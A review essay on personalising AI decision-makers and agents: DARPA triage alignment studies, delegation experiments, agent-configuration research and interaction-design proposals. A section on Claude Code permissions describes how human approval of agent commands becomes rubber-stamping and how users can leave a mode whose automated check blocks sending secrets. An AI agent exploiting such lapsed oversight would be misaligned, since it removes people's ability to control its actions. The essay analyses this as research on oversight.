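In battlefield triage, a medic with limited time and supplies chooses whom to treat first, and experienced people can disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, may prefer different turns but agree that aircraft must stay apart. Suppose two soldiers have equally serious wounds and one belongs to the medic's own unit. Some medics would treat that soldier first, while others would think it wrong to take the unit into account, and more medical knowledge wouldn't settle their disagreement.

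In 2022 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced In the Moment, a research programme on AI for difficult decisions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes these as decisions on which trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists, so researchers can't test an AI's accuracy on them. The programme is based on the idea that people may delegate such decisions to whoever shares their priorities. Its central measure is therefore user alignment, the match between an AI's priorities and those of a particular person on test decisions. MUFASA and MAHALO tried to match a controller's solutions, but an AI that matches a medic's priorities can also apply them to cases the medic has never faced.

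DARPA's In the Moment program took its evaluation method from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers accept a computer's outline if it falls within the range that experts draw. In the Moment likewise compares an AI's decisions with the range of decisions that trusted people make. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes the ambitious goal of the second phase, which began in April 2025, as letting people delegate high-stakes decisions without supervising each one.

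### Measuring a medic's priorities

McVay, de Visser and colleagues report the programme's main results in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They measured four attributes.

| Attribute | What it measures | A choice that would score high |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation counts | Treating the victim of an attack before the attacker |
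| Affiliation focus | How much a patient's connection to the medic's unit counts | Treating a comrade before an equally injured stranger |
| Personal safety | How much the medic puts her own safety first | Waiting for gunfire to stop before reaching a casualty |
| Search or stay | How much she favours looking for more patients | Leaving a current patient to search a building |

Participants made decisions in short scenarios written to bring out these attributes. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains how earlier studies in the programme turned such answers into a profile. Those studies measured how strongly people favoured saving the most lives and how much weight they gave to a patient's likely quality of life.

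An average score was too crude because it hides variation in a person's choices. Someone who usually tries to save the most lives may sometimes treat the most critically injured person instead. In an internal test, averages produced alignment scores mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI systems designed to match perfectly. The researchers switched to a curve showing how often a person's choices fall at each point on the scale. To draw the curve from a few answers, they used kernel density estimation, which replaces each answer with a small hump and adds the humps together.

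Preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 scenarios per person, but the researchers used about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario set in the next. MAHALO's personal models had a similar shortage of data. The profiles do seem to be informative, because McVay and colleagues report that the profiles predicted the order in which people treated casualties in a virtual reality exercise and whom they evacuated, though the paper doesn't give the size of these effects.

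### Steering a language model to a profile

The developers steer an existing language model instead of training a new one for each medic. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) describe an early method that uses two prompts, one telling the model to value an attribute highly and the other telling it to give the attribute little weight. To imitate someone who values fairness, they collected five answers with each prompt. Each high-fairness answer counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each low-fairness answer counted as a vote against. An option with four votes for and one against would score 3 and beat an option with one for and four against, which would score −3.

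The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, chose the option that fitted the target about half the time without steering. With steering, it did so 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones. These models are now old, and the scenarios' options were written so that people could easily see which attribute each one expressed.

Steering can change who gets treated first. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a medic has to choose between an injured thief and the person who tried to stop him. The thief's injuries are worse, so the unsteered model treats him first. When instructed to give great weight to moral desert, the model treats the other person first because of their "moral merit".

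Kitware later limited the language model to rating how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A simple calculation then picks the option closest to the medic's profile. Suppose her profile is 0.2 for merit focus and 0.7 for affiliation focus. An option rated 0.3 and 0.6 differs from it by a total of 0.2, while one rated 0.8 and 0.1 differs by 1.2, so the system chooses the first. McVay and colleagues found that steered AI matched its targets better than unsteered AI on all four attributes, and also on four-attribute profiles taken from real participants.

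### Scoring the match

The programme's studies don't all calculate alignment in the same way. The simplest score is 1 if the person and the AI make the same kind of choice and 0 if they make opposite ones. Cohn and colleagues instead compare the person's curve, P, with the AI's curve, Q, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of the two curves, and D(P‖M) is the sum of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/M(x)) over every point x on the scale. The divergence is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all, so subtracting it from 1 gives a score that rises with alignment.

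In a simplified example, a medic favours her own unit in 80% of test cases. An AI that favours it in 60% of cases has a divergence of about 0.03 and an alignment score of 0.97. An AI that favours it in only 20% of cases has nearly the opposite priorities but still scores 0.72. A score therefore means little without other AI systems' scores for comparison.

Two decision-makers can also have identical curves yet disagree about every patient. If the medic favours her unit in half the cases and the AI favours it in the other half, the divergence is 0. The measure shows whether they lean the same way overall, but someone delegating a particular case would want to know more than that. McVay and colleagues describe their score only as the relationship between a person's decisions in the assessment and the AI decisions that the person saw.

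### From no effect to a clear preference

Cohn and colleagues describe an early trial with 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses, in which alignment did not significantly predict trust. The researchers concluded that participants had not understood the trade-offs clearly enough and that the profiles were based on too few answers. In the next study, they added a standard score for the severity of each injury and showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life.

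The researchers later recalculated the profiles by comparing each participant's answers with those of a larger reference group. With the new profiles, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. This is weaker evidence than a fresh experiment would provide, because they developed the new method after seeing the old one fail for quality of life.

A separate pilot by Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested 263 civilians with no medical training. They trusted a decision-maker more when it made the same kind of choice as they had, but the correlation was only .22 among participants from Amazon's MTurk and .15 among those from Reddit. The abstract says that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the AI, but the paper's estimates suggest the opposite. Compared with offering an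 explanation behind a button, offering no explanation reduced the odds of a higher trust rating by 36% when the AI disagreed with the participant and by about 10% when it agreed. Neither the 36% reduction nor the difference between the two reductions was statistically significant.

McVay and colleagues then analysed results from 64 military medical staff, out of 75 people recruited from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Most of the 75 were combat medics. In the single-attribute part of the study, the researchers measured each person's priorities and picked the AIs that matched them most and least closely. Participants saw decisions from these two AIs and from a baseline AI with no information about their priorities, and rated their trust in each. Another part matched AI to several attributes at once and also asked participants to choose a delegate.

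| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust, one attribute | Correlation with alignment of .22 |
| Trust, several attributes | Correlation with alignment of .23 |
| Choice of delegate, several attributes | Odds ratio of 2.75 for alignment |
| Aligned AI against baseline AI | Participants chose the aligned AI in 85% of forced choices |

All three statistical relationships were significant. An odds ratio of 2.75 means each one-unit increase in alignment multiplies the odds of choosing a delegate by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. According to Kitware, the second phase aimed to raise the preference for aligned AI over baseline AI from 60% to 85%, so this result reached the target.

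### Why weak trust can go with a strong preference

A correlation of .22 means alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Much of the rest may come from differences between people. A cautious medic might give every decision-maker a 2 out of 5, while a more trusting one might give them all a 4. This general attitude doesn't affect which of two delegates a medic chooses, because it applies equally to both.

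Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and everyone rates the aligned AI 0.45 points higher than the baseline. The correlation between alignment and trust is then only about .22, because ratings differ much more between people than between the two AIs, even though everyone prefers the aligned one. If a tenth of the variance in ratings is random, people still prefer the aligned AI about 84% of the time. McVay and colleagues don't report how ratings varied within and between people, so this example shows only that their results are compatible with each other.

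The odds ratio may also make the contrast with trust look larger than it is. The researchers don't state what one unit of alignment represents. If it is the difference between two equally common kinds of AI, an odds ratio of 2.75 corresponds to a correlation of about .27, only slightly higher than the one for trust. If it is a standard deviation, the equivalent correlation is closer to .5.

The 85% figure is easier to interpret, but participants had to choose one of two AI systems. Someone who would rather treat every casualty herself still counts as choosing the aligned AI if she dislikes it less than the baseline. When people could refuse, as in Park and colleagues' study of everyday dilemmas, they often turned down every AI on offer. A better test of shared priorities would replace the baseline with an AI steered just as precisely to another medic's profile. This would show whether people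 want an AI that shares their priorities or simply prefer one with clear priorities.

### When the medic turns out to be a machine

British and American researchers took the method to the UK in October 2025, with trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, explains the procedure but gives no results. The researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure participants' priorities: merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life that treatment might preserve. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a lead medic, simulated by an AI with priorities either close to or far from their own, and decided whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was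 an AI.

Cohn and colleagues also hid whether the decision-makers in their studies were human or AI. This lets researchers measure the effect of shared priorities separately from people's opinions of AI, such as enthusiasm for new technology or distrust of machines.

But the design can't show how willing people are to delegate to something they know is a machine. Knowing this may lower trust in every AI equally and leave the preference for a matched one intact, or it may change what the match means to people. A medic may understand why a colleague favours their own unit but find the same preference disturbing in software. Experiments that compare human and AI delegates have given conflicting results, so the direction of the effect is hard to guess.

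Participants who think they are judging a medic may also assume a trained person's skills and accountability. Some of their trust in a blinded trial may therefore depend on assumptions they would drop if they learned they were judging an AI.

*Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (Lee, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with 132 participants, most of them from a university. Participants chose 13 of 20 patients for a clinic to treat, trying to score as many points as possible while following a rule about how to balance profit against relationships with patients. They then saw the point totals for a fictional partner's selection and could adopt that selection or keep their own. They were told whether the partner was a person or an automated system and whether its goals matched their assigned goals.

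None of the 66 people with a misaligned partner adopted its selection, compared with 39 of the 66 with an aligned one. The misaligned partner had incurred a heavy penalty by breaking the rule, so people were right to reject its selection. The result for the aligned partner is more useful, because 27 people kept their own selection even though the partner's was the best possible. Many cared most about how ill the patients were, whatever goals the experimenter had given them. A forced choice between two delegates would have hidden this reluctance to adopt the aligned partner's selection.

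Among people with aligned partners, 24 adopted the human's selection and 15 adopted the automated system's. Lee reports no significant difference, but the test compared only these two counts and left out the people who kept their own selection. If the groups were equal in size, the rates were 24 of 33 and 15 of 33, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Some participants said they had accepted the human's work to spare the partner's feelings or help the partner's career. In a blinded triage trial, participants might accept an AI's work for the same reasons if they believed it was a human medic.

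### Shared priorities and shared biases

DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide* describes the goal as AI that "we're willing to trust" and would "not be foolish" to trust. The alignment experiments test only whether people are willing to delegate. If a medic always favours her own unit, an AI that does the same is perfectly aligned with her, but her trust rating doesn't show whether she would defend that preference if someone questioned it.

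Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised AI could amplify individual biases, for example by giving low priority to severely disabled patients because a medic cares strongly about quality of life. They argue that military doctrine and ethical rules must limit personalisation, and that a medic's profile should add to these standards without overriding them. They also want developers to look for bias from the start and make each decision traceable.

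This answer is sensible, but they propose it as a principle and don't test it. A rule might require the AI to treat the most serious injuries first and consult the medic's profile only when injuries are equally serious. The thief would then get treatment before the person who tried to stop him, whatever the medic thought of his morals. But a medic with strong views about merit would find this AI less like her, and the programme's results suggest she would be less willing to delegate to it. The 85% preference may not hold for a system that sometimes has to overrule its user's priorities.

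Shared priorities also don't make an AI competent. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) presents the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust. But trust is appropriate only if the AI also judges the medical facts well. Herrmann and colleagues argue that a rational delegator has to weigh an AI's accuracy along with its values. An AI could share a medic's wish to save the most lives and still fail to recognise internal bleeding. The experiments used decisions without a correct answer, so they can't show whether participants would notice such a mistake, or whether sharing the AI's priorities would make them less likely to look for it.

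Sara Gerke, a legal scholar then at Penn State Dickinson Law, told the magazine Proto (2022) that automation bias can be particularly common in emergencies. She wanted triage tools to use models that people can interpret. Kitware's newer method is partly interpretable. A medic could see the ratings for each option and check the calculation that picked one, but couldn't see how the language model arrived at the ratings.

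Matching the AI's priorities to the medic's also leaves out the patient, who bears the consequences of a triage decision. McVay and colleagues suggest that AI could one day act as a patient's advocate, bringing the patient's lifestyle and treatment priorities into medical decisions.

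## Letting users set up their own agents

In the air traffic and triage studies, researchers recorded a person's decisions and built an AI to match them. Users can also tailor an agent themselves by writing the rules or prompt it follows, choosing its personality, or setting what it may do without asking. An air traffic controller might instruct a system to keep aircraft eight miles apart, turn the faster one behind the slower, and ask her before changing an altitude.

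A controller who writes her own agent's instructions states her preferences directly, so nobody has to infer them from a few dozen solutions. But the result now depends on her skill as well as her preferences. If she forgets to mention storms, the agent may follow her rules exactly and steer an aircraft into one. Two controllers who want the same thing can also end up with very different agents because one writes better instructions.

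### Programming an agent for a shared risk

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied delegation with a game about paying now to avoid a shared loss later. Each of six players started with 40 coins and gave 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 120 coins, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose it.

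In some groups, participants played the game themselves. In others, each participant picked one of five ready-made agents, such as one that always gave 2 coins. A third set of participants programmed their own agents. They set the agent's first contribution and a threshold for the others' total in the previous round, then chose what the agent would give when that total was above, equal to or below the threshold. The last set of groups mixed three people with three agents taken from successful groups.

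| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that participants programmed | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think agents helped because they commit their owners to a plan. A player who has delegated can't lose her nerve halfway through or stop giving to punish someone else. But the samples are too small to establish that agents helped. Groups using agents succeeded in 20 of 23 cases and groups without them in 8 of 12, and a gap this large in the agents' favour would arise by chance about one time in six. Groups that programmed their agents succeeded no more often than groups that picked them.

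Programming an agent may have made delegation more attractive. An earlier version of the study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), reports that most participants would rather play the next game themselves, but that more of those who had programmed an agent would delegate again.

A larger experiment was less favourable to agents. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, put 460 people into groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 coins and a 50% risk of loss if it missed the target. At that risk, a group that gives nothing keeps 20 coins per person on average, the same as a group that shares the target equally. Some participants could give 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, and others could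 give any whole number from 0 to 4.

Participants who delegated filled in a table of how much their agent should give for each average contribution by the others. They could add a second set of rules that took over once the account reached a certain amount. After the game they saw the results and each other's settings. They then learned that they would play again with the same group and could reprogram their agents first.

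With three amounts to choose from, the delegating groups gave more in both games than the groups that played for themselves. The delegating groups' accounts averaged 92 coins in the first game and 80 in the second. With five amounts, there was no significant difference in giving. The two sets of groups reached the target at similar rates when there were three amounts. With five, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached it in each game, compared with about half of the delegating groups.

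An average of 80 coins is little use if the results vary widely. If one group collects 95 coins and another 65, they average 80, but the second group misses the 80-coin target. Terrucha and colleagues describe this as accuracy without precision. If the account holds 74 coins before the last round, people who play for themselves can see this and add the missing six. An agent's owner can't step in, and the settings didn't include a rule for the last round, so four agents that each give 1 coin would bring the total to 78, two short of the target.

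When people reprogrammed their agents, they adjusted their contributions in the right direction. Those whose agents had failed gave more in the second game, and those whose agents had succeeded gave less. A group that left all its agents unchanged would have got the same result again, so the new settings caused the shift. Groups that had played for themselves and failed tended to give less the second time, although there were only seven such groups. But with five amounts, delegating groups were still much less successful in the second game than people playing for themselves. They had learned from one round of feedback whether they had given too much or too little, but that is not enough to coordinate four sets of rules.

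### Skill at instructing an agent

In the collective-risk game, people's agents could differ because people wanted different things. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) removed that possibility by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for two AI agents, one to buy a used Toyota and one to sell it. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between those prices divided $4,000 between them. Participants earned more when their agents gained more. They could simulate negotiations and rewrite their instructions as often as they liked.

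The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated directly, which suggests that AI did not even out people's abilities. According to Imas's slides on the study, participants' measured characteristics explained about 17% of the variation and the content of their prompts about 63%, while better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to write such prompts "machine fluency". *Agentic Interactions* also reports that some differences linked to gender and personality ran the opposite way from those in direct negotiation, so a good negotiator may be poor at instructing agents.

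In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold, or on their sale prices after controlling for asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12.

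The two results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic built each agent's prompt from an interview that Claude conducted, so writing badly was less of a disadvantage. Anthropic also tested only one kind of instruction, whereas Imas and colleagues had people write a whole strategy. Aggression may also be the wrong thing to ask for. MIT Sloan describes a 2025 contest between agents that participants had instructed, in which cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

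The most worrying result of *Project Deal* is that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale). Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one trial market and the weaker model in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily be chance. A user who is satisfied with her agent may never find out that different instructions or a stronger model would have served her better.

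### Personal data and personality

Users can also decide how much an agent knows about them. *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 people whose agents wrote messages for them in a work meeting or a family discussion about travel. Each agent used no personal data, any relevant personal data, or only the data the person was willing to disclose. It also had one of three levels of autonomy: it asked before sending each message, asked only when it detected sensitive information, or sent every message without asking.

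Compared with using no personal data, unrestricted use increased privacy concerns and reduced trust and willingness to use the agent, although the researchers had expected trust and willingness to rise. When the agent respected people's limits, concern and trust were about the same as with no personal data, and willingness to use the agent was highest. The harmful effects of unrestricted data use were weaker when the agent asked people only about sensitive messages, apparently because they felt more in control. The researchers assigned the settings, so the experiment shows how people react to a configuration but not whether they would choose a good one.

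Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, tested whether an AI's personality should suit its user. They paired 1,258 people with AI agents to make advertisements for a think tank. Each agent's prompt described a randomly chosen personality, high or low in each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Another 1,168 people rated the 7,266 advertisements.

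The same AI personality helped some people and hindered others. Extraverted people made worse advertisements with a conscientious AI, while conscientious and open people wrote better text with it. An extraverted AI improved the text of extraverts and worsened that of agreeable people. Conscientious people wrote worse text with an agreeable AI. Whether the person and the AI had similar or different personalities doesn't explain the pattern, and Ju and Aral acknowledge that they couldn't have fully predicted it.

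Despite the paper's title, the three largest effects were all harmful. In the largest, prompting the AI to be conscientious rather than the opposite had an effect 0.39 standard deviations worse for the most extraverted people than for the least extraverted. In those three pairings, the AI questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more, which may partly explain the harm. No pairing reliably affected how people rated the teamwork, so a user couldn't have identified a good partner by how well they seemed to work together. The prompts changed the AI's style only slightly, and the model, GPT-4o, is now old. MIT Sloan notes that Ju and Aral have founded a company to sell this kind of pairing.

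### Three forms of customisation compared

The table sets these studies beside those that matched an AI to a user's solutions or priorities.

| Form of customisation | What fitted the user | Outcome | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching solutions (MUFASA) | Replays of a controller's own solutions | Acceptance | Up |
| Matching solutions (MAHALO) | A model of each controller's solutions | Agreement, compared with optimised advice | Up in one case, down in one, no clear difference in two |
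| Matching priorities (battlefield triage) | An AI steered to a medic's priorities | Trust and choice of delegate | Up, weakly for trust and strongly in forced choices |
| User set-up (Fernández Domingos and colleagues) | Rules the user programmed | Group success, compared with ready-made agents | No difference |
| User set-up (Terrucha and colleagues) | Rules the user programmed | Contributions and success, compared with playing in person | Contributions up with three amounts, no clear change with five; success unchanged with three, down with five |
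| User set-up (Imas and colleagues) | Instructions the user wrote | Gains from a negotiation | Up or down with the user's skill |
| Personal settings (Zhang and colleagues) | Personal data | Privacy concern, trust and willingness to use | All worse with unrestricted data; willingness up when the agent respected limits |
| Personal settings (Ju and Aral) | The AI's personality | Quality of advertisements and teamwork | Quality up or down with the pairing; no reliable effect on teamwork |

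### Why the effects change direction

Non-systematic variation means delegation or adoption changes as customisation increases, but in no consistent direction. MAHALO is the clearest case, and outcomes across the table are just as mixed.

Unstable preferences are one possible cause, since MUFASA's controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions. Unstable preferences should make customisation less useful, but they don't explain why a customised system would do worse than an ordinary one. They also can't explain the car negotiations, where everyone had the same fixed goal and the results still varied widely.

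Some of the contradictions come from measuring different things. In Terrucha and colleagues' three-amount game, people who delegated gave more without succeeding more often. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a bargaining experiment with 243 people, participants preferred an AI that advised them, but groups gained most when the AI made offers itself. Which design looks better therefore depends on whether a study measures preference or gains. Differences in measurement can't explain every contradiction, however, because MAHALO's effect changed direction on a single measure.

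A better candidate is the quality of the alternative, because studies measure the benefit of customisation as a difference:

benefit = result with the customised system − result with the alternative

In the collective-risk games, the alternative to using a programmed agent was playing in person. Agents did about 21 percentage points better than people playing for themselves in the 2022 experiment (87.5% against 66.7%), but about 41 points worse in the later experiment with five amounts (about 50% against 91%). About two-fifths of this 62-point change came from people playing for themselves, who did 24 points better than in the earlier experiment. The rest came from the agents doing worse. Similarly, MAHALO's personal advice did best when compared with optimised turns that came late and left an unusually wide gap. The aligned AI in the triage study was also compared with a weak alternative,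 the uninformed baseline.

The effect of delegation also depends on the task. Terrucha and colleagues varied how many amounts players could choose from when giving, which significantly changed the effect of delegation on contributions in both games, mainly by changing how people behaved without agents. With three amounts, someone who wanted to give less than 2 coins had to give nothing, which may have provoked the others to stop giving. With five amounts, that player could give 1 coin instead.

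Differences in the task and in the uncustomised alternative together explain reversals better than unstable preferences do. This explanation is still partly inferred after the fact, because the two collective-risk experiments also differed in group size and risk, and none of the studies in the table deliberately varied how good the alternative was. When users write the instructions, results would also vary with their skill, even if the task and the alternative stayed the same.

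### When every user sets different permissions

If each user decides what an agent may do without asking, the same product will also have more authority for some users than for others.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, differ widely in how much they let it do without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule by June 2026 that let the agent run certain commands without permission. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced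 users give the agent more freedom.

A single level of automation can't describe a deployment in which users set up their own agents. On the ten-step scale, a developer who approves each command is at level 5, while one who skips the checks is at level 7 or above. If half the controllers in a centre worked at level 5 and half at level 7, the average would be level 6, where a controller has a short time to veto each turn, even though none of them would be working that way.

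Counting users can also understate how much authority the system has. Suppose five controllers review every turn and use the system for 20 turns a shift, while another five let it act alone and use it for 80. Half the controllers review the system's work, but 80% of its turns go out without review.

Even the settings don't show how much control a user has. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated check. Still, users who approve commands without reading them have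 delegated those decisions to the agent, whatever their settings. People looked harder at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. While the check is on, it ignores the broadest rules users have written. Organisations can set their own default, as Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees. Such defaults reduce the variation, but users who can switch modes will still bring some of it back.

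### Training, certification and accountability

Users who set up agents need practice in finding what their instructions leave out. A useful exercise would run a trainee's agent and a well-configured one on the same cases, including some the trainee is unlikely to have thought of, and show her where the results differ. Free experimentation isn't enough, since the participants in the car study could run as many simulations as they liked and still got very different results. Users' own satisfaction is also an unreliable signal, as *Project Deal* found.

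Testing the default settings gives a certifier little evidence about a system that users can change. The certifier could restrict permissions to a fixed set and test the riskiest combinations. This works less well for written instructions, because nobody can list every prompt that a user might write. The certifier would instead have to rely on limits that instructions can't override, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Similarly, Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the organisation. To send them, a user has to leave the mode that uses this check or run the command herself, so a certifier would also need to control changes of mode.

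Accountability is harder to settle when the harm comes from a gap in the instructions, a danger Imas and colleagues call "specification hazard". *Acting with AI*, a proposal for liability law, points out that the user may not have fully chosen the steps that led to the harm, and the developer may not have foreseen them. It distinguishes cases in which the agent drifts on its own, serves purely as a tool, or plans together with the user. To apply these distinctions, an investigator would need a record showing which instructions and permissions were in force at the time and whether the user, her employer or the developer had set them.

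Memory is a poor substitute for that record. In the mixed groups of the first collective-risk experiment, 80% of the 15 people whose groups failed thought the humans had contributed more, though the agents had given very slightly more. A log of approvals shows what someone approved, but not whether they considered it. If a controller approved a dangerous turn after 50 routine requests, the Claude Code experiment suggests she may well not have considered the turn at all. In that case, her employer bears part of the responsibility, because it decided how many requests she had to answer.

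## Proposals for designing the interaction

Designers choose how many requests a controller has to answer, what the system shows her and what it may do while she is busy. Several proposals try to guide these choices without treating the system as a colleague. Few have had much testing, and some of the tests measured what people prefer, which may differ from what helps them.

### Separate settings for four kinds of control

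A colleague who takes over a job usually does the work, decides how to do it and answers for the result. An AI can do the work without being able to answer for it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides delegation into four parts that a user could set separately.

| Setting | What it controls | A controller's possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | How much of the task the AI performs | The system works out each turn and sends it |
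| Collaboration | How far the person stays involved | She passes on pilots' reports of ice while it works |
| Leadership | How far the AI directs the activity | The system picks which conflict to solve first |
| Authority | Which actions need a person's approval | Altitude changes wait for her |

The proposal comes from a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. It covered 45 hypothetical scenarios in nine areas of life, such as booking travel, adjusting the heating and coping with distress. For one scenario from each area, each person rated how much of the task they wanted the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Of the 2,601 ratings, 15% were for the AI doing the entire task and 16% were for it doing none. Average ratings ranged from 1.5 for mental health to 2.4 for travel.

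The evidence that the four parts are separate is mixed. After adjustment for people's other answers, how much collaboration they thought a task needed did not predict how much of the task they wanted the AI to do. This supports separating collaboration from execution. But people who wanted the AI to take the lead also tended to want it to do more of the task.

People asked the AI to carry out the task in 48% of the written answers, to help or work alongside them in 66%, and to do both in 26%. Requests for help were less common in answers that also asked the AI to carry out the task (53%) than in those that did not (78%), perhaps because short answers had room for only one request.

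Authority has the weakest support because no rating question measured it. Wheeler and colleagues drew it from written answers, including one from a person who wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept approval, choice or the final say for the person. More people may have taken this for granted, and those who wanted no AI at all weren't asked the question.

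A proper test would give people a working agent with either four controls or one, then record whether they set the four differently and whether their results improved. More controls could also make results worse, because each is another setting a user can get wrong, and users who write their own instructions already get very different results depending on their skill.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

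Someone has to choose whether software gives advice, comments on a plan or does the work itself, whereas a human colleague moves between these roles and rarely has to announce which one she is taking. *Choose Your Agent* compared the three roles in a bargaining game played in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, without knowing the others' values. On each turn, one player offered a trade and the other two accepted or declined.

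The 243 participants played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. They could always ignore the help and act for themselves. The researchers took their figure for groups without AI from an earlier experiment with 72 people.

| Kind of help | What the AI does | Group's gains as a share of the maximum | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggests a move, which the player can change | 54% | 44% |
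| Coach | Comments on the move the player has planned | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | Makes the move, with no veto | 62% | 19% |
| None | Nothing | 54% | 21% |

The delegate may have raised groups' gains by offering larger and more uneven trades that benefited both sides, whereas people tend to propose cautious one-for-one swaps. Players changed or replaced about 30% of the offers the adviser suggested, and they kept their own planned offer about 70% of the time when using the coach.

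The delegate's advantage is uncertain. The 8-point gap between groups with a delegate and groups without AI was significant on its own (p = 0.03) but not after correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from a separate experiment, so chance differences between the two sets of participants could have contributed to the gap.

It is also unclear whether individual players were wrong to want control. In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate to make an offer gained slightly more than those who did (21.8% of the group's maximum compared with 20.1%), and both gained more than players without AI (17.9%). If these differences are real, a player could keep control and still benefit from the good offers that other people's delegates made. However, players chose whether to use the delegate, so those who used it may have differed in other ways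 from those who didn't.

The instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI played better than people, so players who preferred an adviser may just have been unsure how good the AI was. A follow-up should show players how they did with each kind of help before they choose. It should also use an AI that is strong at some trades and poor at others, because users have more reason to want a veto when its performance is uneven. The AI in this experiment was better than people on average, which favours handing everything over to it.

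### Support for single steps of reasoning

Giving users a finished recommendation with reasons encourages them to treat it like a colleague's, although those reasons may have played no part in producing it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people cues, which are separate pieces of information that help with particular steps of their own reasoning. For example, an air traffic controller might see that a third aircraft will reach the lower altitude in four minutes, or that two possible turns would leave the same distance between aircraft.

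The researchers tried the idea on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give, whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure, and when to remove fluid with diuretics. Guidelines leave much of this to their judgment. The researchers trained a model to find the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database and built eight types of cue from their records. Some cues described the patient, for instance by highlighting unusual features. Others gave the risk of a bad outcome, showed what other doctors had done in similar cases, or named a possible treatment.

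After observing six intensive care teams, the researchers asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while deciding on four difficult cases, three of them with cues. They identified 11 ways in which cues influenced the doctors' thinking. For example, one doctor reconsidered a plan on seeing that "pretty much nobody did that". Another compared outcomes to choose between two treatments. Even a rejected cue could help, because explaining the rejection sometimes led to a better-supported diagnosis.

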